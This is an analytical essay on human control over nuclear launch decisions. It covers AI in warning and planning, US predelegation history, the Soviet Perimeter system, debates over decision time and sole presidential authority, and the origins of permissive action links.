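Every briefing shapes a president's decision, even without AI, and so do the human planners who write the strike book. If shaping the decision were enough to remove control, no president would ever have had control. Shanahan concedes that some of AI's smaller effects may not differ much from those of the pre-AI era, and that humans are highly fallible.

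Supporters of the upstream view can reply that control depends on how well a leader can question the source. A commander can ask a warning officer what she saw and why she is confident, and she is answerable for what she says. A classifier may output only a score. A language model can generate answers to follow-up questions, but a fluent explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion. Two command centers that rely on the same model may also make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two crews who looked at the data separately. The objection therefore refutes the claim that software removes control whenever it shapes what a leader sees, but not the more modest claim that control shrinks as that shaping becomes harder to question.

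The scope of a ban is also unclear. Rule-based programs count as AI on Saltini's definition, so a literal ban on AI would remove software that warning crews already depend on. A ban limited to newer models would still need a rule for indirect uses, such as intelligence reports that a language model helped to write. Supporters can answer that some cases are clear, such as a language model that recommends strike options to the president. A government could ban those uses and require disclosure of the rest. This is workable, but it gives the least protection against the indirect influence that worries Shanahan most.

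Finally, older systems without AI also fail. Saltini recounts that both superpowers found automated warning prone to false alarms and concluded that people had to verify the data. Saltini and Pan hold nuclear-armed states responsible for preventing an accidental launch whether their systems run on "floppy disks or frontier AI". A state that keeps AI out still has the faults of its existing software, and may give up a tool that would have caught some of them.

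The usual reply is that failures in older systems are easier to understand. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), rule-based systems reach consistent decisions that people can replicate, while neural networks may not. This slightly overstates the difference, because an unaltered trained classifier will normally give the same output for the same input. Its output is harder to predict when an input differs slightly from any in its tests. But being able to trace a fault helps the engineers who repair the system afterward more than the officers who have a few minutes to judge an alarm. Those officers need evidence from a second, independent source, whichever kind of software raised the alarm.

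## The view that automation can preserve or extend human control

People who hold this view make two claims. The moderate claim is that AI can give leaders better information and more time, and so fuller control over the decision. The stronger claim is that leaders can exercise control in advance by setting conditions under which a subordinate or a machine will act if the leaders are dead or out of reach. These claims need separate support, because evidence that AI improves missile warning does little to justify automatic retaliation.

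### Better information and more time

The leaders of US Strategic Command make the moderate claim. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) said that AI would make decisions better informed and more timely, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Three weeks later he complained that some people had heard the opposite. CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), a transcript from a Washington think tank, records his explanation. His staff could not get through terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor", and AI could help them sort reconnaissance reports and track the state of their own forces. He also wanted AI to speed up planning, so that if the president asked for something, he could return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

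Faster planning could help or harm human control. Better software might give a president in a hurry more choices than the existing book of options. But when a president calls for options unprompted, the two hours of planning also give lawyers and advisers time to object. Cutting the planning to a few minutes helps only if someone reserves the time saved for hearing objections.

At the same annual conference in 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said he expects AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could spot them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. That would leave more time to warn leaders. This seems a stronger argument that AI can gain time than the claim that it can process a missile alarm faster. Faster processing can save no more than part of the missile's flight time, while signs that a rival is preparing for war might appear days before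 a launch.

Correll also gave a counterargument. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* quotes his warning that adversaries could use AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". If both sides get faster, American leaders may have no more time than before. Cotton worried about AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly, and he asked for research on it and on the "cascading effects of AI models". The command's leaders therefore accept part of the upstream argument but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it.

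In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say AI might also help orders reach the forces. This would strengthen positive control, because a president has little control over forces that don't receive orders. The same officials say that humans must be in "or at least on the loop", which is weaker than the official American commitment to have a human in the loop.

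### Depp and Scharre's conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, support the moderate claim with conditions. They argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and the resilience of second-strike forces, which can still retaliate after absorbing an attack. But they think it unrealistic to expect someone who has watched a machine for hours to take over correctly the moment it fails. They want the Pentagon to specify whether the human is only a backup or has to take part in the analysis.

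One of their examples concerns the wording of an alert from software trained to detect when a missile is being fueled. An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong in the circumstances. The detection is the same in both cases, and using the better label takes no extra resources.

They also ask whether nuclear uses of AI should require two independent systems, trained on different data with different algorithms. This would extend the idea behind dual phenomenology from sensors to software. A second system should help against an attacker who has learned to fool one of the models, but would help less with a gap common to both, such as the lack of data from a real large-scale nuclear attack.

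Depp and Scharre would keep nuclear weapons off drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send out an armed drone as a signal, or to have it in position, before deciding whether to strike. Until the drone returned, control of the weapon would depend on a radio link and onboard software. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver. Senior US officers dislike the idea of nuclear-armed drones, but in 2024 no official policy ruled them out. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in principle go on patrol.

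Scharre and Depp hoped in 2024 that China might accept the principle of human control, and in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) they count its joint statement with the United States as "a valuable first step". They also report that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for example on cybersecurity for NC3. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That is only partly reassuring, given Shanahan's concern about AI in intelligence reports.

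### Predelegation from Eisenhower to Johnson

Long before AI, the United States tried control in advance by giving instructions to people rather than machines. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives the chronology. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in 1957 and instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands in late 1959.

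*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that no commander would assume authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting for him. Yet the conditions for using nuclear weapons were broad. The European commander could have responded with them if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany by conventional means.

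Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarized the four emergencies it covered:

| Emergency | Permitted response | Contact with the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Defensive use against the attacking forces | Not required if the delay would make defense impossible |
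| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Defensive use by naval and air forces | Not required if the delay would make defense impossible |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union | Every effort required |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Use against the hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

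Someone still had to judge whether an emergency met these conditions. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. Bundy warned Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that Eisenhower's requirement was enough. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent one. He nevertheless recommended the updated instructions in March 1964.

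The authority may also have spread further than Eisenhower intended. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, he was concerned that commanders should not pass it down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had done so. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington, and his subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

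The clearest failure was in the rule itself. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the instructions code-named "Furtherance," in force until October 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for a nearly automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the instructions so that commanders could make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. His adviser Walt Rostow said of the old plan, "This was dangerous," and Johnson approved the change the next day.

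By then China and the Soviet Union had been openly hostile to each other for years. Burr finds it unclear why nobody had separated them in the instructions sooner. Leaders were alive and able to correct the rule throughout, and Johnson had approved a version of it four years earlier. Secrecy probably contributed, because outsiders could not criticize a rule they had never heard of. In September 1964 Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, a claim Bundy privately considered inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". Whether any US predelegation remains today is not public.

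### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated more of the process. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", dates from the 1980s and was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The outline below combines Depp and Scharre's description with the account in David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009):

1. Senior commanders switch the system on, presumably in a crisis.
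2. A network of sensors looks for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors find it, the system waits for a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
4. If no signal comes, launch authority bypasses the normal chain of command and passes to a relatively junior officer on duty.
5. The duty crew can launch special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they fly.

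On this account, the detection, the waiting and the transfer of authority were largely automatic, while people switched the system on at the start and acted at the end. Accounts conflict about whether people had to act at the end. Hoffman, who relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it. In some other descriptions, Perimeter launches by itself once someone has switched it on. Yarynich's direct experience makes his version more credible, but it leaves open whether the crew had to launch once certain conditions were met or were free to wait or refuse, which would have given them a much larger role.

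There is little evidence about the present system. Depp and Scharre cite Russian statements that it was "combat ready" in 2011 and had been "improved" by 2018. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online threat against Donald Trump. The threat contained no technical information, though it suggests that the system still has some propaganda value. The public record does not show what the improvements were, whether a crew still makes the last decision, or whether the system uses any machine learning.

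### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in *War on the Rocks* in August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US counterpart to Perimeter. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it. They suggested an AI-based system that could do all three fast enough, using responses that leaders had chosen beforehand. Unlike Perimeter, which was supposed to let leaders take their time, this system was meant for attacks that left them no time to decide.

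Most responses were hostile. Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that the idea "should remain a dead issue". Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that year that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to bring in AI. Depp and Scharre believe US policy already appears to prohibit such a system, but they want an explicit promise never to build one. They would respond to the new missiles by strengthening the forces that can survive a first strike.

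They also see advantages in a law, since a later administration could not drop it without Congress. A bill introduced in the House in April 2023 would have barred funds for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress had set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for the missile defenses planned under President Reagan.

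Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but faster missiles do not make retaliation impossible. Submarines at sea would survive a strike on Washington, however quickly it came. The harder question is who would be left to give them orders, and a government can answer that without letting a machine decide whether to launch. It can disperse the president's successors, protect its communications or, with the risks already described, predelegate launch authority. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government.

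### Whether a rule set beforehand is human control

Leaders who write such a rule can consult advisers and think for months, which they cannot do once missiles are in flight. In that sense, the rule resembles the strike options that planners prepare years ahead. It may also improve the decisions of leaders who are still alive. A president who expects retaliation to follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and Depp and Scharre describe relieving this pressure to launch as a purpose of Perimeter. The benefit is plausible, but it depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait. It also doesn't apply to a machine designed to respond before the missiles land, which would act on the same uncertain warning.

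The main objection is that nobody can revise the rule after the people who wrote it have died. The attack might have come from a country they had not considered, or the attacker might have launched by mistake and be trying to say so. The concern is realistic, because the response under "Furtherance" did not even depend on which country had attacked.

A subordinate can make up for some of this. A commander acting under Eisenhower's instructions could ask whether an explosion was an accident, keep trying to reach the president, and change his mind after sending bombers. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* includes an instruction to tell the crews of retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Perimeter's duty officers might have been able to refuse, but in a bunker cut off from their superiors they would have had little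 information except the system's own indicators. With fully automatic retaliation, nobody could question or refuse a launch.

If meaningful control requires someone who can understand, question and refuse, automatic retaliation cannot qualify, but predelegation can, provided the subordinate has independent information and is free to do nothing. Defenders of automatic retaliation can reply that it takes control from no one, because it acts only when the leaders are already dead. But the system has to infer their deaths from lost communications and explosions, and an accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could meet the same conditions while the leaders were alive and trying to get through.

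## The view that decision time and sole authority matter more than AI

On this view, human control over nuclear launch was weak even before AI. One person may have to decide within minutes, based on a warning that nobody can fully confirm, and no one else can overrule the order. Most advocates of this view wrote about missiles and presidents rather than software, but their figures can be used to estimate how much difference AI could make.

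### The timeline of an attack

A land-based missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a president wants to retaliate before the missiles land, every step has to be finished within that time. The table gives published figures for the main steps, taken from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

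| Step | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | Up to 3 | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Warning crews judge whether it is real and pass it on | 3 to 4 | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| A commander briefs the president | 0.5 to 1 | Blair (low figure), Union of Concerned Scientists (high figure) |
| The order goes out and the silo missiles launch | Up to 5 | Blair |

The longest of these figures add up to 13 minutes. That leaves 17 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight, or two minutes of a 15-minute flight, to get senior officers and the president onto a call and make the decision. The steps can also take longer. In two false alarms, warning crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data and lost their posts for it. At that pace, a president facing a submarine attack would have no time to decide.

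Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists put it at 12 minutes at most and probably much less, and Blair at six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best. In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, he allows only two minutes for launching silo missiles, which leaves up to 28 for warning and decision together. His two figures imply that nearly all of that time is spent establishing that an attack is under way and getting the president ready to decide. The estimates probably differ mainly over how long that takes, since nobody seriously disputes the missiles' flight times.

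Ronald Reagan, who expected to have six minutes to decide, wrote in his memoirs, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" The president may also have less help than the procedure assumes. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, including North Korean missile launches, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line.

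### Why silo missiles create pressure to launch

This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch under attack. A president who waits for the missiles to land, and survives, can take hours or days to decide.

The main reason not to wait is that the United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose locations Russia knows. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back later, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, but a silo missile can only launch or stay where it is. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue in their book *The Button* that the threat of losing these missiles could force a president "into a dangerous corner". A president who expects to be killed, or to lose contact with the forces, has another reason to hurry.

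Official US policy is not to rely on launching under attack. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, that several administrations have held this policy. They think the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely.

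Critics reply that practice doesn't match the policy. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had in effect built a process that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this "jamming" the president, and reports that it was still normal in exercises after President Obama told the Pentagon to find more decision time. Chambers and colleagues describe some improvement by 2019, when the scripts for these calls had become more conversational and training focused less on a massive attack. Both accounts depend on insiders, and outsiders can't easily check them.

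### One person's decision

The president's sole authority rests on his constitutional role as commander in chief and on a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this power, which "History had given him." The arrangement keeps the decision in civilian hands, which Blair considers a real virtue, but it also means that nobody can veto a terrible order. Blair thinks an attempt by Strategic Command to cancel one would almost certainly come too late.

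Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Milley asked officers to call him in similar circumstances. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would have had no duty to follow either instruction. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told her he wasn't very worried about a president who orders a launch out of the blue. He saw much less protection against "the president being erratic in a war", when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

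Much less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. Almost nobody published on the subject between a 1975 report to Congress and *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais's 2019 study of all nine nuclear-armed states. Britain and France leave the decision to one political leader. India announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorize nuclear use, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority made up of civilian and military leaders. Russia's defense minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but it is unclear whether the president needs their agreement. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system.

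These descriptions may be unreliable. The Nautilus Institute's *France* warns that most public accounts come from governments, and that historians have found several cases where people overstated how centralized control was. President Johnson's claim that he alone controlled the American weapons was one of these cases.

The time pressure is also mainly an American and Russian problem. In 2016 only those two countries kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Britain and France had submarine missiles at lower readiness, and the other five nuclear-armed countries stored their warheads separately. The group reported that the Chinese military had begun to argue for a warning system and missiles on alert, so China's position may have changed since.

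### Proposed remedies

The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to remove launch under attack from its war plans and take its silo missiles off alert, without waiting for Russia to do the same. Perry and Collina support both steps. There is a precedent for the second in President George H. W. Bush's 1991 order to take 450 older silo missiles off alert, which maintenance crews carried out within two days. A 2012 commission under General James Cartwright, another former head of Strategic Command, proposed a posture that would give leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat. Blair wanted to scrap the silo missiles entirely and rely on submarines, which can wait months for orders. His first priority would have been to protect the command system and get the president and his successors to safety.

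These proposals would greatly reduce the risk of a launch in response to a false warning, because nobody would have to decide before impact and leaders could wait to see whether any missiles landed.

A second group of proposals would require someone else's consent. Most of them, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes, aim to prevent an unwise first strike:

- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary confirm that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal.
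- A 2025 bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the defense secretary to certify a first-strike order to Congress.
- A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which they reintroduced in 2025, would require Congress to approve a first strike.

All three exempt retaliation, because a president under attack would have no time to consult. They would therefore not stop a president who mistakes a false warning for an attack from launching. Similarly, taking missiles off alert would do little to stop a president determined to strike first with submarines.

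Blair thought the Betts-Waxman idea was one of the strongest of its kind, partly because it would also guard against a forged order. But he warned that the attorney general's approval would be a formality unless lawyers settled the hard questions beforehand. He worried that under the Markey-Lieu bill, Congress might be too slow if a North Korean strike seemed imminent, and that once Congress approved, the president could still make a terrible decision alone.

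Knight-Boyle is more skeptical of shared consent. An official the president appointed is a weak check on him, and a veto by an unelected official may be unconstitutional. If retaliation also required two people to agree, the country might be unable to respond because one of them was dead or out of reach. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she means this as an argument against the weapons.

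### The case for keeping missiles on alert

Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch. If Russia knows that the silo missiles might be launched before its warheads arrive, it can't count on destroying them and has less reason to try. A president with that option can still choose to wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that the submarines would survive and could retaliate, which is enough to deter any rational attacker. Chambers and colleagues accept that Russia could not destroy a large part of the US force without first finding the submarines. The extra deterrence from prompt launch therefore seems small.

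But the defenders think the danger is small too. Chambers and colleagues call the probability of a massive launch on a false warning "extremely low". Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, adds that nobody he had met in almost 40 years of nuclear seminars knew of a threat conference that asked a president to consider nuclear use. This is compatible with Blair's claim that presidents have received several ambiguous warnings in recent years, since a president can be notified of a warning without being asked for a decision. The disagreement is largely about which of two very unlikely disasters is more likely, a disarming attack that prompt launch would have deterred or a mistaken launch that it would make possible. Neither has happened, so there is little data to settle the disagreement.

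The other main objection is that in a crisis each side might rush to put its missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The Obama administration's 2010 review rejected taking missiles off alert for this reason. A bipartisan commission had also rejected it in 2009 and called for more decision time instead. Perry co-chaired that commission but later supported taking missiles off alert.

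The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that there would be no race if the war plans no longer included launch under attack, because the United States would have no reason to put the missiles back on alert. This is a good answer as long as presidents stick to the policy and Russia believes they will. Either would be hard to guarantee in a crisis, when crews might be able to restore the missiles within about a day. Two practical problems would also remain. Chambers and colleagues expect crews to lose proficiency when their missiles are off alert, and Weaver told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems, which were built to run continuously, fairly often fail to restart.

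### Who gets the time that software saves

According to the table, software that detected and assessed an attack instantly would save at most seven minutes, while dropping launch under attack would gain hours or days. This is the strongest reason to think that the deadline matters more than AI. Chambers and colleagues, who want to keep prompt launch, agree that even perfect detection would add "only additional seconds or minutes". They see more promise in spotting an adversary's preparations earlier, having senior advisers rehearse and making communications more resilient. The Air Force was already leading work on a visual display to help presidents understand a crisis faster, and Chambers and colleagues think such a tool could free some time for deliberation.

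Seven more minutes would still matter in a submarine attack, because they would raise the president's time to decide from two minutes to nine. But the president might not get them. Early-warning radars, which the United States developed in the late 1950s, gave 15 minutes or more of warning and allowed it to put land-based missiles on alert from 1962. The Soviet Union couldn't do the same until it had its own warning system in the early 1970s. Better warning thus made the rushed decision possible. It also improved safety by allowing the United States to keep armed bombers on runways instead of in the air after one carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland in 1968.

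Timed exercises with and without the new software would show how any time it saves is used. If the president's stand-in joins the call earlier and the decision deadline stays the same, the leader has gained time, but if the deadline also moves earlier, faster operations have used up that gain. It would also help to know whether radar confirmation arrives before the decision and whether rivals respond by putting more of their missiles on alert. Governments keep nearly all such information secret. Chambers and colleagues ran two tabletop exercises to test their ideas, but they describe many of their conclusions as subjective.

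The argument from decision time is weaker for slower crises. Chambers and colleagues think a president is most likely to consider prompt nuclear use after an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, when there might be hours or days to decide. The president would then depend on intelligence about the damage and the adversary's intentions. Misleading software could distort that intelligence even without time pressure, and taking missiles off alert would not prevent it.

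## What coded locks on nuclear weapons control

Only the president may order the use of U.S. nuclear weapons, but this rule does not physically stop someone else who has one. The United States therefore relies partly on the permissive action link (PAL), a coded device that blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The officials, officers and engineers who argued over these locks in the early 1960s disagreed largely about whom the locks should constrain. The possibilities included a disturbed soldier, an allied army, a thief and the American military itself.

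### American weapons in allied hands

Congress's first concern was allied access to American nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited foreign governments from possessing. When Congress loosened the rules on nuclear cooperation in 1958, officials assured it that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the planes and missiles meant to carry them. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to put strike forces on alert with complete American weapons aboard allied planes and missiles. The Pentagon did not promptly tell the congressional committee overseeing atomic energy, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

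A subcommittee toured the European bases late in 1960 and came back angry. Part of the quarrel was that the law prohibited foreign "possession", while the Pentagon had built its procedures around American "custody". NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean enough American control that anyone without authorization would need force to get at a weapon, but it didn't specify how much force. Some missiles in allied units needed one American and one allied key, so American custody "hung by the thin thread" of a single key, in the words of the Pentagon's history. The subcommittee wanted a PAL on every weapon in NATO Europe.

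Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, already had a suitable device, although its engineers had invented it to prevent accidents. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that a missile warhead can carry sensors that prevent it from arming until it has flown. A demolition charge that soldiers carry into place undergoes nothing as distinctive as a flight, so a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, had designed a switch that responded only to a particular signal from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, learned of the switch at a routine briefing in 1960 and then joined the congressional tour as its scientific adviser. After returning, he realized that whoever controlled the signal would control the weapon, even on an allied airfield.

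Sandia has since kept locks and safety devices strictly separate. A safety device should prevent detonation until the last practicable moment, when the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. A lock should open soon after a valid order arrives so that forces can prepare. A PAL therefore cannot replace the devices that prevent a nuclear explosion in a plane crash or a fire.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for the new locks. Their mid-1961 paper concluded that everything about the custody and control of the weapons was satisfactory, according to National Security Archive commentary reprinted by OpEdNews. After reading the paper for the State Department's legal adviser, John Pender felt that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. He thought locks could not stop someone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove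 the main reason to try.

That August, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to urgently review control over the weapons in Europe. The task force found that the arrangements for weapons under American control were adequate. It recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, and advised the government to give priority to coded locks. Stevens reports that Sandia had called the device a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive".

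### The 1962 directive

In April 1962 Kennedy approved stationing more American weapons with allied forces and, in the same directive, ordered urgent work on PALs. On 6 June he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, published with its attachment as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The memorandum committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons then or later with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

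The attachment is more informative than the order. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four objectives that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Protecting a weapon against one psychotic individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
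4. Making sure that a weapon would be useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first objective at least in part. He expected that fully meeting the fourth would require further development, to ensure that a weapon destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the second out of his review because it was not a technical question. The available equipment left "something to be desired", he wrote, but it would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. He did not promise that a lock would go beyond deterrence and prevent a determined military unit from using a weapon in its possession.

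Officials had not settled these aims before the engineering began. After visiting the laboratories in 1962, General Maxwell Taylor reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that Sandia was working on a fairly simple lock against deliberate misuse. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory were working on a much more complex lock that would also resist tampering. It would take several years and would not fit existing weapons. Both groups had set their own objectives. Taylor thought they needed to be told, among other things, which level of the chain of command would hold the code.

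Wiesner answered that the code "could be held at any echelon of command". If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. He meant to reassure people who feared that locks would slow the forces down. But it also means that the same lock can produce very different kinds of control. The lock constrains everyone in Europe if the code is kept in Washington, but if the guarding officer has the code, it constrains others, such as an allied pilot or a thief, and not that officer.

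The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, estimated the cost and completion date of five programs. Each was broader than the one before.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
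| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV plus the US weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Option III would have covered the allied forces that had alarmed Congress. Kennedy chose Option V at more than twice the price, and most of the extra money went to locking weapons held by American units. He had evidently accepted Wiesner's third objective, which treats "our own" forces as a possible source of unauthorized use. But the order applied only to NATO weapons, not to the long-range missiles in the United States.

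Work on the locks continued until at least the second half of 1964, and probably longer. Some later accounts say it was finished by September 1962, three months after Kennedy signed, but documents from the time rule that out. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority, which is unlikely if the work was already finished. That November Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the procedures for the new devices. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), from July 1964, came with an installation schedule that listed requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966. The mistaken date may come from the Jupiter missiles, since Taylor expected Sandia's simple lock to be ready for them in the fall of 1962.

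The number of weapons grew as the locks were installed. The stock of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rose by 60 percent between 1961 and the end of 1963, according to the Pentagon's history, and in June 1964 President Johnson noted "with concern" how many more his officials planned to assign to allied forces. The locks may have made this growth easier to accept, as Kennedy's pairing of the two in April 1962 suggests. If so, the wider spread of weapons offset some of the safety the locks provided, though there is no way to tell how much.

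### Later locks and slow adoption

Later permissive action links (PALs) were harder to defeat. Codes grew from four digits to six and eventually twelve, designers limited the number of wrong tries, and some locks could disable the weapon. Some also accepted several codes, which lets a president release one group of weapons while the rest stay locked.

American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized any nuclear strike, as one article in *War on the Rocks* explains. The danger of unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, when leaders most need to keep the war from growing. Separate codes can help if the president releases only the ones the strike requires, but they don't constrain a unit that has already received its code.

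Military objections were partly about reliability and partly about trust. A lock adds one more thing that can fail, and a unit that loses contact with its headquarters may never receive the code. The batteries and chargers in the early equipment gave so much trouble that Sandia sent engineers to Europe to work on the problems with the troops. Stevens recalls officers who felt that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them, and he writes that some still resented it decades later. Managing the codes also created new work, and by the end of 1964 the program had a process for two teams to do it (Howard, 1964, *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee*).

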